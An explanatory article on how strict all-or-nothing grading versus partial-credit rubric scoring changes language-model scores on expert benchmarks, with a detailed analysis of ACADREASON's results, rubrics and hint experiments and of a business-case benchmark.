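# Near-zero scores on graduate-level reasoning benchmarks under strict grading, and how the failures are diagnosed

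## How the same answers earn a strict score and a partial-credit score

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Graduate-level problems resemble the work of a doctoral student or a practising professional, such as proving a theorem, reconstructing the argument of a research paper, advising a company or deriving a result in physics. Answers can run to a page or more, and a long answer is often mostly right but wrong in one place. Benchmark designers have to decide how much credit to give such an answer, and on several expert benchmarks that choice makes the difference between a moderate score and one close to zero.

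Suppose an economics examiner lists eight requirements for a good answer, including a proof that the equilibrium is unique. A model's answer meets all of them except the proof. It earns 7/8, or 88%, if each requirement carries equal credit, but 0 if only complete answers count. If the model missed one of eight requirements on every question, the same answers would average 88% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

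### Rubrics, judges and passes

The examiner's list is a rubric, a set of explicit requirements that a grader judges one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which give separate marks for several dimensions of quality, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Some rubrics cover only the final response, while others also cover the reasoning chain, the written steps by which the model reached it.

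Human experts take a long time to apply a rubric to thousands of long answers, so many benchmarks use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for its test of everyday inferences from pictures and video. The judge, Claude Opus 5, receives the question, the rubric, the model's answer and a reference answer, which the benchmark supplies as correct. It marks each criterion as met or unmet and gives a one-sentence reason. It is instructed to treat the reference answer as true wherever the two answers disagree, so a mistake in the reference answer becomes a mistake in the score.

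Judges can also be too lenient. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, asked models to write texts that followed up to ten simple instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword. With five instructions, the program accepted 57.4% of the answers as fully compliant, while GPT-4o as judge accepted 81.5%.

Both scores use the same verdicts, which are 1 for each requirement the model met and 0 for each one it missed. The partial-credit score is the average of all the verdicts, which is the share of requirements met. The pass rate under strict grading is calculated by multiplying the verdicts within each answer, then averaging the products over all answers. One missed requirement makes an answer's product 0, so this rate is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every requirement. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for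 financial information, adds a weighted score, for which experts divide 100 points among each question's requirements.

Strict and partial-credit scores can differ more when the rubric is longer. Of the 522 tasks that Guo and colleagues released, 71.5% have a single criterion, so the two scores are the same on those tasks. The questions in *FinFIRST* average 5.7 requirements, so the scores can differ much more. Threshold scoring is a compromise in which an answer passes if its partial credit reaches a cutoff. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, sets the cutoff at 85% and requires every rubric component to score at least 3. Its pass rate of 31.72% would drop to 7.38% at a cutoff of 95%.

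"Strict" grading can mean three things. Rubric strictness requires the answer to meet every item on a list. Final-answer strictness compares only the end result, a number or a formula, with the reference answer. A long calculation can fail because of one slip, and bad reasoning passes if it happens to reach the right value. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, calls the latter "fortuitous correctness". Repeated-attempt strictness requires the model to answer the same question correctly on every one of several attempts.

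Mean@k is average accuracy over k attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, and *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, uses pass^k for the share that it solves every time. Researchers usually estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. If c of N attempts are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is 1 − C(N−c, k)/C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. A model that gets a question right in 2 of 10 attempts has a mean accuracy of 20%, a pass@3 of 1 − 56/120, or 53%, and a pass^3 of 0, because any three of its attempts include a wrong one. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the pass@k formula assumes independent attempts and fails if N counts the test cases run on a single submission.

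### Why almost-right answers so rarely pass

Suppose a question has n requirements and a model meets each independently with probability p. Its expected partial-credit score is p, regardless of n, but its expected strict score is p^n because it must meet every requirement. The p^n formula also applies to a reasoning chain whose final answer is right only if every step is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes it as (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate per step, and shows that it never exceeds e^(−εn), so success decays exponentially with the number of steps.

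If each question has ten requirements, a model that meets each requirement 80% of the time passes 10.7% of the questions. At 95% it passes 59.9%, and at 99% it passes 90.4%.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Pass rate, 5 requirements | Pass rate, 10 requirements | Pass rate, 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
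| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

Real requirements are rarely independent, and positive correlation between them raises the pass rate. In a hypothetical benchmark of ten-item questions, a model meets every item on the easy half of the questions and each item on the hard half with probability 0.6. It meets 80% of the items overall and passes 50.3% of the questions, compared with 10.7% if it met every item independently with probability 0.8. The pass rate is higher because the misses cluster in the hard half, where further misses on an answer that has already failed don't lower the strict score.

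Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how correlation between tests changes the chance that an AI model passes every test required for its release. A good model that passes each of twenty tests with probability 0.95 passes them all with probability 0.358 if the tests are independent. If the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3, the probability rises to 0.555.

In *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026), teams of three AI agents, one unable to hear, one unable to speak and one unable to see, had to defuse a simulated bomb by cutting the right wires. On a basic version with one cut, the teams succeeded 79% of the time. If five cuts were independent and each succeeded at that rate, teams would complete all five 31% of the time, but they managed 52%. Li and colleagues explain that after one successful cut, a team can reuse the protocol it used to pass on the answer. Each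 measured rate comes from only 63 episodes, so the size of the gap is approximate.

Scores on rubric criteria are also correlated. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria across 210 attempts had an average correlation of about 0.60. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a single estimate of overall answer quality accounts for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. These figures can't be used directly in Pollanen's calculation, which uses the correlation of unobserved scores behind each pass or fail, but they suggest that p^n will usually underestimate the pass rate on a real rubric.

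However, the chance of meeting each requirement (p) can itself fall as the number of requirements (n) grows. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of whether coding models obey instructions, even the best models scored below 90% on a single instruction, and most of the leading ones fell below 50% with three or more. *SWE-IF* attributes this drop to the multiplication of probabilities, but a model that followed each instruction 90% of the time would still follow all three 73% of the time. Multiplication alone would bring a model below 50% at three instructions only if it followed each one less than 80% of the time. Harada and colleagues found that accuracy per instruction fell as they added more, though far less than the pass rate did.

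Without an assumption about how the requirements depend on each other, the partial-credit score sets only wide limits on the pass rate. If each answer is graded on n equally weighted requirements and the partial-credit score is s, the pass rate must lie between 1 − n(1 − s) and s. With ten requirements and a score of 80%, the lower limit is negative, so any pass rate from 0% to 80% is possible. Calculating the actual pass rate requires the verdicts on the individual items.

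### Why strict scores stay near zero and then rise fast

A model that improves from p = 0.50 to p = 0.65 on ten-item questions gains 15 points of partial credit, but its expected pass rate rises only from 0.1% to 1.3%. The same gain from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the pass rate by 49 points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that on long tasks, if accuracy per step is constant, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without error, which is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A model with a low p can earn a fair amount of partial credit and still pass nothing, as some strong models of 2025 did on ACADREASON, a benchmark of academic research questions.

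Researchers debated this curve in 2023 as "emergent abilities." *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had used the term for abilities absent in small models but present in large ones, and had collected tasks on which performance stayed at chance up to some scale and then rose sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came mainly from the choice of metric. They used the p^n model, with n counting tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) instead of requirements. If the chance of a correct token climbs smoothly with model size, the chance of getting every token right stays flat for a while and then climbs steeply. They acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent.

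"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability can come from the choice of metric. Four GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers jumped with scale when measured by all-or-nothing accuracy. The same outputs improved smoothly when measured by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer. On a larger test set, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

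Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete in training, whose jump height grows gradually while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. But the post argues that not all sudden gains in score are a mirage. Multi-step reasoning requires every step to be correct, and until someone has solved a hard task, people may not know how to divide it into parts whose success they could forecast.

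Wei gave the main reply in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He wrote that people want exactly correct answers on many tasks, and that any partial credit for answering 37 to 15 + 23 would be arbitrary. He had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match performance. He also pointed to tasks where partial-credit metrics jump at the same scale as the strict one.

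Later work gives him some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice tests and found the same tipping point under accuracy and under continuous metrics, such as the probability of the correct option. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance correlates poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the numerical index of emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues used for part of their BIG-Bench analysis. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall short of the index's threshold, even though the last step looks abrupt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the suddenness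 as contested.

Both sides accept that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden leap, and for grading expert answers this matters more than what they dispute. A pass rate that climbs from 1% to 50% is therefore weak evidence of a new kind of ability. Wei's point about exactness also holds, because a proof with a gap does not prove the theorem, however much partial credit it earns.

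### What a score of zero means

On a benchmark of 50 questions, the lowest pass rate above zero is 2%. Let r be the model's true pass rate over all the questions of this kind that the benchmark could have included. The chance that the model fails 50 independent questions is (1 − r)^50, which drops to 5% when r is 5.8%. A score of 0 out of 50 therefore rules out only true rates above about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n failures and no successes, so lowering it to 0.6% would take 500 straight failures.

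The standard error bar does not reflect this uncertainty. It is calculated as the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed rate, so it is exactly zero when the observed rate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods suited to small samples. It also warns that benchmark questions are often correlated. Fifty questions drawn from ten source papers carry less information than fifty unrelated ones, so even 6% is too low an upper limit for them.

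Under the p^n formula, a model can meet most of the requirements and still score zero. Suppose each of the 50 questions has ten independent requirements and the model meets each one 70% of the time. Its true pass rate is then 2.8%, and it has about a one in four chance of passing none of the 50.

### Missing steps, wrong premises and unsupported claims

Researchers sort errors into named types, called failure modes, to find out why answers fail. Three failure modes recur most often in studies of expert reasoning.

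- **Missing step:** the answer omits something that the argument needs. Example: a proof about all whole numbers covers the even ones and never reaches the odd ones.
- **Wrong premise:** the argument starts from something false, or contrary to the problem. Example: a physics solution assumes that mechanical energy is conserved, although the problem specifies friction.
- **Unsupported claim:** the answer asserts something for which neither the question nor the argument gives grounds. Example: a business plan states that customers will accept a price rise, with no data about the customers.

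These error categories overlap. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical deduction, gives an example in which a model uses the rule "if A and B, then C" to conclude C knowing only A. One grader could record a missing step, because the model never established B, and another could record an unsupported claim, because nothing justifies C. In a second example, the text says that John visits the hospital, and the model adds the premise that he has cancer. *PHANTOM RECALL* classifies speculative premises like this as "unsupported assumption", but other researchers might count them as wrong premises. This makes percentages from different classification schemes hard to compare.

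The three errors can also reduce partial credit by very different amounts. An answer with a missing step may fail only one requirement, while a wrong premise near the start can invalidate every result that depends on it. Under strict grading, an answer with either error scores zero.

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) found that four failure modes dominated models' incorrect proofs, with little change between easier and harder problems. It reports that single steps were often wrong or lacked rigour, and that models also hallucinated and left arguments incomplete. *ARBOR* (2026) traced the reasoning chains of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and linked its wrong answers most strongly to deductions that nothing earlier in the chain supported. When the model made a deduction that could not follow from the information it had, its own checking caught the error in fewer than a third of cases.

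## ACADREASON: research questions on which strong models of 2025 passed none

In October 2025 a team at the Chinese phone maker OPPO released ACADREASON, a benchmark of 50 questions that each ask for the main findings of a recent academic paper. *ACADREASON* (Gui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pass rate and a partial-credit score for every model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two widely used models that year, each met more than a fifth of the requirements but passed no questions.

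### From 430 papers to 50 questions

The team began with 430 papers from leading journals and conferences. Ten specialists cut these to 50 purely theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025, ten each in computer science, economics, law, mathematics and philosophy. Annotators who held or were studying for a master's degree or higher then turned each paper into a single question that a model could answer without seeing the paper.

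For each question, the annotators wrote a reference answer with definitions, derivations and conclusions, then drew a rubric from it. They were told that each rubric item should contain one step or fact, allow a clear yes or no, and depend as little as possible on the other items. They also prepared three kinds of hint for a separate experiment. Three experts in the field checked whether each question had clear limits and contained the information needed to answer it.

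One economics question comes from a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Finance*. Many investors consider a project that may be good or bad. Each receives a private signal about its quality, and the project goes ahead if at least one of them invests. The model must prove that in equilibrium investors take part only if their signal reaches a threshold, and that this threshold is unique. It must then work out the distribution of the number who take part as the number of investors grows without limit. This distribution approaches a Poisson with mean τ for a bad project and λτ for a good one, where λ measures how much more likely the most favourable signal is when the project is good than when it is bad. Finally, the model must find a formula for τ.

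The derivation turns on the investor whose signal lies exactly at the threshold, who must break even when nobody else invests. The chance that nobody else invests is e^(−λτ) for a good project and e^(−τ) for a bad one. Let π₀ be the prior probability that the project is good, and π* the probability at which investing breaks even. Then

π₀/(1 − π₀) × λ × e^(−(λ−1)τ) = π*/(1 − π*),

which gives

τ = ln[λπ₀(1 − π*) / ((1 − π₀)π*)] / (λ − 1).

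The rubric has separate items for explaining why a threshold arises, proving that it exists and is unique, defining τ, and stating the two Poisson distributions. A model could find the right formula for τ and still fail the question because it assumed the threshold was unique.

### One judge, two verdicts

GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, is the judge model, and it returns two kinds of verdict on every answer. The first, s, is 1 if the response contains all the information in the reference answer and contradicts none of it, and 0 otherwise. The second, c, is 1 for each rubric item that the response fully meets, and 0 for an item that it meets partly or not at all. Gui and colleagues define the two scores as

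pass rate = 100 × (sum of s over the 50 questions) / 50

partial-credit score = 100 × (sum of c over all rubric items) / 250.

GPT-5-mini decides whether a response passes by comparing it with the reference answer, separately from its verdicts on the rubric items. A response can therefore meet every item and still fail because it omits something that the rubric left out. A response that misses an item should not pass, since the reference answer is supposed to satisfy the whole rubric, but the procedure does not rule this out. Gui and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-5-mini and human graders, so we don't know how large its errors are on these questions.

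### The scores of October 2025

The models in the upper part of the table worked without tools. The agents in the lower part could also search for information.

| System | Pass rate | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 4% | 33.4% |
| gpt-oss | 4% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 22.3% |
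| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 15.9% |
| OAgents, running on GPT-5 | 34% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 28% | 53.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 20% | 30.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 14% | 47.1% |

Apart from GPT-5, no model without tools passed more than three of the 50 questions, so the pass rate barely separates them. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and the older general model DeepSeek-V3 each passed one question, though their partial-credit scores differ by almost eight points. GPT-4.1 passed none and o3 passed two (4%), a difference well within the uncertainty of a 50-question test. Even for GPT-5, which passed eight, the 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 29%.

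The table leaves out Qwen3 and Kimi K2 because the October 2025 paper gives them identical results in every field, to the decimal place, which is very unlikely for two different models. In the separate baselines for the paper's hint experiment, Kimi K2 again scores 20.3% for partial credit, but Qwen3 scores 30.4%. The Qwen3 row in the main results is probably an accidental copy of Kimi K2's.

OAgents, which runs on GPT-5, passed 17 questions, while GPT-5 alone passed eight. Gui and colleagues attribute the gap to agents' ability to look up recent academic knowledge that models without tools lack. But every question came from a paper published between 2023 and 2025, and the team describes no measure to keep the agents from finding that paper online. OAgents gained most in mathematics, where it passed five questions and GPT-5 none, and in computer science, where it passed three and GPT-5 none.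 In philosophy it passed one and GPT-5 two. One would expect this pattern if OAgents sometimes found the theorem it had to prove, though better research skills could also produce it.

No results for later models appear to have been published, so the zeros are evidence only about models of 2025. Gui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeat the 2025 scores in the abstract of the version of their paper that appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

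Newer models have been tested on other academic benchmarks. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a set of 80 tasks that students wrote for AI agents, has a more generous pass rule that counts 50 to 74 points as a partial success. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 71.9 points and passed 55.0% of the tasks. MiniMax M2.7, the weakest of the six models, averaged 63.1 points. A cutoff of 80 points separated the two more clearly, with Opus passing 46.2% of the tasks and MiniMax 23.8%. On 23 of the 80 tasks, no model passed. The tasks and grading differ too much from ACADREASON's for these results to replace missing ACADREASON scores.

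### How GPT-5 passed more questions than its partial credit predicts

The published scores can be used to test the p^n formula, which assumes independent requirements, though Gui and colleagues did not do this. The test requires the number of rubric items per question, which the formula printed in the paper gets wrong. That formula implies 250 items in total, which would make each worth 0.4 points, but GPT-5's score of 40.5 is not a multiple of 0.4. The paper also states that rubrics vary in length with the complexity of the problem.

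The percentages fit a total of 395 items, with 111 in computer science, 107 in mathematics, 76 in economics, 53 in philosophy and 48 in law. For example, GPT-5's 13.5% in computer science is 15 of 111, and its overall score is 160 of 395. Fourteen of the 19 rows in the results table match these counts in every field. The other five rows, for Claude Sonnet 4 and four agents, may be missing some answers. One agent, WebThinker, has pass rates of 22% and 11% in two fields, which are possible with nine questions but not with ten.

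The ten philosophy rubrics in the released dataset, *Acadreason benchmark*, have 53 items in total, which matches the number implied by the scores. Six of the ten computer science rubrics have 52 items in total, and the longest of those six has 11. The other four would need almost 15 items each to reach the 111 implied for the field. Either those four are unusually long, or the released rubrics differ from the ones used for scoring.

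The table below applies the formula to GPT-5, using the average number of items per question in each field.

| Field | Items met | Items per question | Pass rate predicted by p^n | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 15 of 111 | 11.1 | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 55 of 107 | 10.7 | 0.08% | 0% |
| Economics | 35 of 76 | 7.6 | 0.3% | 20% |
| Philosophy | 30 of 53 | 5.3 | 4.9% | 20% |
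| Law | 25 of 48 | 4.8 | 4.4% | 40% |
| All fields together | 160 of 395 | 7.9 | 0.08% | 16% |

For the whole benchmark, the predicted pass rate is 0.405 to the power of 7.9, or 0.08%, and GPT-5's actual pass rate was about 200 times as high. Some of this gap comes from treating different fields as one. Averaging separate predictions for the five fields gives a higher figure, 1.9%, because law and philosophy have short rubrics and GPT-5 did fairly well on them. That is still only about one pass in 50 questions, and GPT-5 had eight.

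Correlation between rubric items probably explains much of the rest. GPT-5 passed four law questions. If those answers met every item on rubrics of average length, they account for about 19 of the 25 law items it met, and its other six answers met only about 6 of 29. Its law answers would then have been either complete or poor. In mathematics it met 51% of items, compared with 52% in law, but passed no questions. Mathematics rubrics are more than twice as long, and a model that proves most of a theorem can easily leave one part undone. However, this comparison involves very few questions. If four passes fell at random among 20 questions, all four would land in the same field about 9% of the time. A zero in one field of ten questions rules out only true pass rates above about 26%.

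The judge, GPT-5-mini, may also have passed answers that missed rubric items. Tongyi DeepResearch passed six of the ten law questions and met 30 of the 48 law items. If those six questions had rubrics of average length, complete answers to them would account for about 29 items, leaving one for the four failed answers. That would be low, since GPT-4.1 met 15 items while failing all ten questions. Alternatively, the six questions Tongyi passed may have had short rubrics.

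The uneven number of rubric items across fields also affects the overall partial-credit score. Each question counts equally towards the pass rate, but computer science and mathematics account for 55% of the rubric items. If each field had the same weight, GPT-5's partial credit would be 43.9% instead of 40.5%.

### What was missing from GPT-5's answer on design patents

Gui and colleagues analyse failures through one case, a law question on the misuse of the word "counterfeit" in disputes over design patents. A design patent protects the appearance of a product. The word suggests a fake that may also be dangerous, but a product can infringe a design patent and still be safe. The rubric's four items required an answer to identify the legal fallacy in using the word, refute the supposed link with safety, analyse why the usage arose, and describe its effect on the courts. OAgents met all four.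 GPT-5 met only the first and last, so it received half the partial credit and did not pass.

On safety, GPT-5's answer kept to the association between counterfeits and harm to consumers and never stated that a design patent does not certify a product's quality. This is a missing step, but one could also call it a wrong premise, because the answer relied on a link that it was supposed to reject. The answer also missed a step on the origin of the usage. It mentioned the procedural advantage that the word gives to patent holders but did not connect it to the "coordinated lobbying strategy" that the rubric required.

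Gui and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 lacked depth of reasoning, not knowledge, but the case does not establish that. Whether a group of companies coordinated its lobbying is a historical fact, and a model that doesn't know it can't reliably infer it from legal doctrine. OAgents, also running on GPT-5, found this fact, but it had search tools that GPT-5 alone did not. Elsewhere in the paper, Gui and colleagues attribute the advantage of agents to retrieved knowledge. Their explanation is more plausible for the refutation of the safety claim, because that refutation follows from what a design patent is.

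The analysis records no unsupported claims by either system, but the rubric had no item that would have caught one. It lists required content, so an answer loses points for omissions but not for invented facts, unless they contradict a requirement or the reference answer. The analysis also covers only one law question, which the authors selected, so it can't show how common each kind of error was across the other 49 questions.

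Two months later, a partly overlapping team published a broader classification of errors, for agents that write research reports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 419 rubric items and 14 categories of failure, and found that even the best agents often fabricated content that their evidence did not support. The agents had less trouble understanding what a task required than finding evidence and combining it. Because the tasks were different, these results can't replace the error counts missing for ACADREASON, but they suggest that an answer with a perfect score on a list of required points may still contain unsupported claims elsewhere.

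### Why hints about method helped most

To find out what the models lacked, Gui and colleagues gave ten of them three kinds of hint. Background hints summarised earlier work on the problem, definition hints explained the paper's key concepts, and methodology hints described the theoretical tools for the argument. Each model tried the questions with each kind of hint alone and then with all three. In the table, the first number is the pass rate and the second is the partial-credit score, both in percent. The last column gives means calculated from the published results.

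| Hints | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 / 40.5 | 4 / 33.4 | 0 / 24.7 | 0 / 21.0 | 4.2 / 26.7 |
| Background | 16 / 42.5 | 12 / 38.0 | 2 / 24.6 | 2 / 26.3 | 7.2 / 32.7 |
| Definition | 24 / 50.9 | 10 / 48.9 | 2 / 30.6 | 0 / 29.9 | 8.4 / 37.9 |
| Methodology | 34 / 64.3 | 28 / 56.2 | 14 / 40.8 | 8 / 42.8 | 16.0 / 48.1 |
| All three | 40 / 67.8 | 26 / 60.8 | 11.3 / 49.3 | 20 / 51.6 | 20.3 / 54.2 |

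Methodology hints added 21 points of partial credit on average, compared with 11 for definitions and 6 for background, and nearly quadrupled the average pass rate. o3's pass rate fell from 28% to 26% when it received more help, a difference of one question. Claude Sonnet 4's 11.3% is impossible on 50 questions, so either the run was incomplete or the figure is wrong.

Gui and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that ACADREASON tests command of deep methods more than knowledge of easily found background. But a methodology hint can also give away part of the answer. For the question about investors, the hint is to prove that the threshold exists by using the zero-profit condition of the marginal investor, who must break even as the only participant. One rubric item requires almost exactly that argument. In a philosophy question on shared moral understanding, the hint identifies the aim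 of interpersonal justification, and one rubric item requires the answer to identify that aim. The annotators had instructions to keep final conclusions out of the hints, but a hint can still include what a rubric item requires without including the conclusion.

The results by field fit this second explanation at least as well. Methodology hints raised GPT-5's partial credit in philosophy from 56.6% to 90.6%. Many philosophy items ask only whether an answer includes a particular view or topic, so a hint that names the topic can raise the score a lot. In computer science, the hints raised GPT-5's partial credit from 13.5% to 37.8%, and none of the 11 models in the breakdown by field passed a question. A computer science question still requires a long derivation even when the model knows the method. Gui and colleagues found smaller gains in computer science and mathematics than in the other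 fields, and suggest that these two demand deeper reasoning while the others depend more on outside knowledge.

With all three hints (the background, the definitions and the method), GPT-5 passed 20 of the 50 questions (40%), more than OAgents passed without hints. Some of the remaining failures must come from errors in carrying out the argument or from leaving parts of it out, but the hints are too broad to show which. Milestone experiments, which give a model correct intermediate results, can locate the failing step more precisely.

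### Questions that ask for a whole paper

The annotators had to cover a paper's full contribution with one question, so some tasks are much larger than the term "graduate-level" suggests. One computer science question reads, in full, "Refute the Pach-Tardos conjecture for 0-1 matrices." The conjecture limits how many ones a large grid of zeros and ones can contain while avoiding certain patterns. The source paper, presented at a leading algorithms conference in 2025, refuted it by constructing grids with far more ones than the conjecture allows. A model that fails this question without tools has failed to reproduce a research discovery in a single response, which is only weak evidence of how it would do on a doctoral student's ordinary problems.

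Other questions combine several tasks, although the annotation guidelines rule out composite questions. One mathematics question is about sorting with a pop stack, which stores items in a pile and releases the whole pile at once. The model must characterise which sequences a pop stack can sort, count them by matching them with a family of lattice paths, design an algorithm that runs the process backwards, and extend the results to several stacks in parallel, with rigorous proofs throughout. The reference answer covers all these tasks, so the model must complete every one to pass.

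In philosophy, the difficulty is often guessing which answer the annotators had in mind. *Acadreason benchmark* includes the question "What is the relation between liberalism and socialism?" The rubric for this question requires John Rawls's replies to several of Karl Marx's criticisms of liberal society, but the question mentions neither philosopher. A model could write a well-argued essay on other thinkers and meet none of these requirements. The methodology hint mentions both Rawls and Marx, so any gain from it would partly reflect learning what the graders wanted.

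The selection rules were not always followed either. The benchmark was supposed to exclude empirical research, but its philosophy set contains two anthropological studies based on fieldwork, one on pig feasts and elections in West Papua and one on women in Uganda who pay their own brideprice. A model can't work out by reasoning what an anthropologist observed in a particular town, so it has to know the study or find it.

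Some rubric items are also much easier to meet than others. In the question on patchwork ethnography, a way of doing fieldwork in short visits, one item requires only that the answer discuss patchwork ethnography, which almost any response on the subject would do. A single item in a computer science question on data structures requires three separate formulas, although the guidelines call for one step or fact per item. A model that gets two of the three right earns nothing for them. The low partial-credit scores in computer science therefore reflect coarser items as well as harder problems.

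At least one rubric item appears to be a mistake. The rubric for the computer science question on spanners, which are sparse subgraphs that roughly preserve the distances in a larger graph, begins with "Correctly define the free energy function related to factor graphs." That concept comes from statistical physics and has no evident connection to the question or the rest of the rubric. A complete and correct answer would miss this item but could still pass, because GPT-5-mini uses the reference answer to decide whether a response passes.

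## Business school cases scored under two rules

Business schools teach with cases, long accounts of a real or invented organisation facing a decision. Publishers distribute them with a written solution for the instructor. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned 238 cases into 615 questions for language models. They scored every answer twice, once giving credit for each requirement it met and once giving credit only if it met them all. The best models met almost nine in ten requirements but gave a complete answer to only about half the questions.

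The questions cover 18 disciplines. One requires valuing a luxury carmaker at its public offering, including the effect of a sharp fall in a currency. Another requires advising a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote an excellent clinician who does not fit the hospital's collaborative culture. The models received the whole case and the question in one prompt and had no tools.

Patel and colleagues used language models to draw the questions and rubrics from the instructors' solutions, and people reviewed the questions and solutions. The rubrics have 8,369 equally weighted items, an average of 13.6 per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge model, marked each item as met or unmet. An answer counted as complete if it met every item, so both scores come from the same verdicts. On ACADREASON, by contrast, the judge decided separately whether an answer passed.

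| Model | Partial-credit score | Complete answers | Complete answers predicted by p^n | Average partial credit of incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% | 19% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 32.0% | 6% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% | 11% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 32.4% | 5% | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 58% |
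| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% | 18% | 76% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and the average rubric length. Sonnet 4.6 completed more than twice as many answers as it would have if its misses had fallen independently, so the misses must have clustered in some of the answers. Its incomplete answers missed 23% of their items on average, or about three items on a rubric of typical length. Most of them were therefore good drafts with several gaps rather than one small omission.

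Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, partial credit rose by only 4 points while the share of complete answers rose by 14. Progress then slowed. GPT-5.4 gained about one point of complete answers over GPT-5, and Claude Fable 5, a much larger model released in June 2026, did about as well as Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues suggest that Fable 5's developers concentrated on software engineering. The rubrics may also limit scores. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all missed the same 521 items, or 6.2% of the total. Some of these may be points that only the instructor thought of, and missing even one makes an answer incomplete.

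### Strategy answers and decision analysis answers

The gap between the two scores varies widely by discipline. The table gives averages for Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Discipline | Questions | Partial-credit score | Complete answers | Average partial credit of incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and government relations | 12 | 95.0% | 69.4% | 84% |
| Decision analysis | 21 | 91.9% | 82.5% | 54% |
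| Strategy | 110 | 89.5% | 41.5% | 82% |
| Leadership and organisational behaviour | 102 | 85.1% | 40.8% | 75% |
| General management | 34 | 84.4% | 26.5% | 79% |
| Operations and service management | 31 | 81.0% | 25.8% | 74% |
| Finance | 87 | 80.4% | 36.4% | 69% |
| Marketing and sales | 22 | 80.1% | 31.8% | 71% |

Strategy and decision analysis are less than three points apart on partial credit, but models completed twice as many of the decision analysis answers. Incomplete strategy answers met 82% of their rubric items on average, while incomplete decision analysis answers met only 54%. One likely reason is that 19 of the 21 decision analysis questions are numerical. A calculation tends to be either right throughout or wrong from an early step onward, whereas a strategy essay can leave out one consideration without damaging the rest. Finance is also mostly numerical but does not show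 the same pattern, so differences in rubric length or difficulty probably matter too.

A question's discipline is a poor predictor of its difficulty. Patel and colleagues found that discipline and question type together explain about 5% of the variation in partial credit, while the case a question came from explains about 22%.

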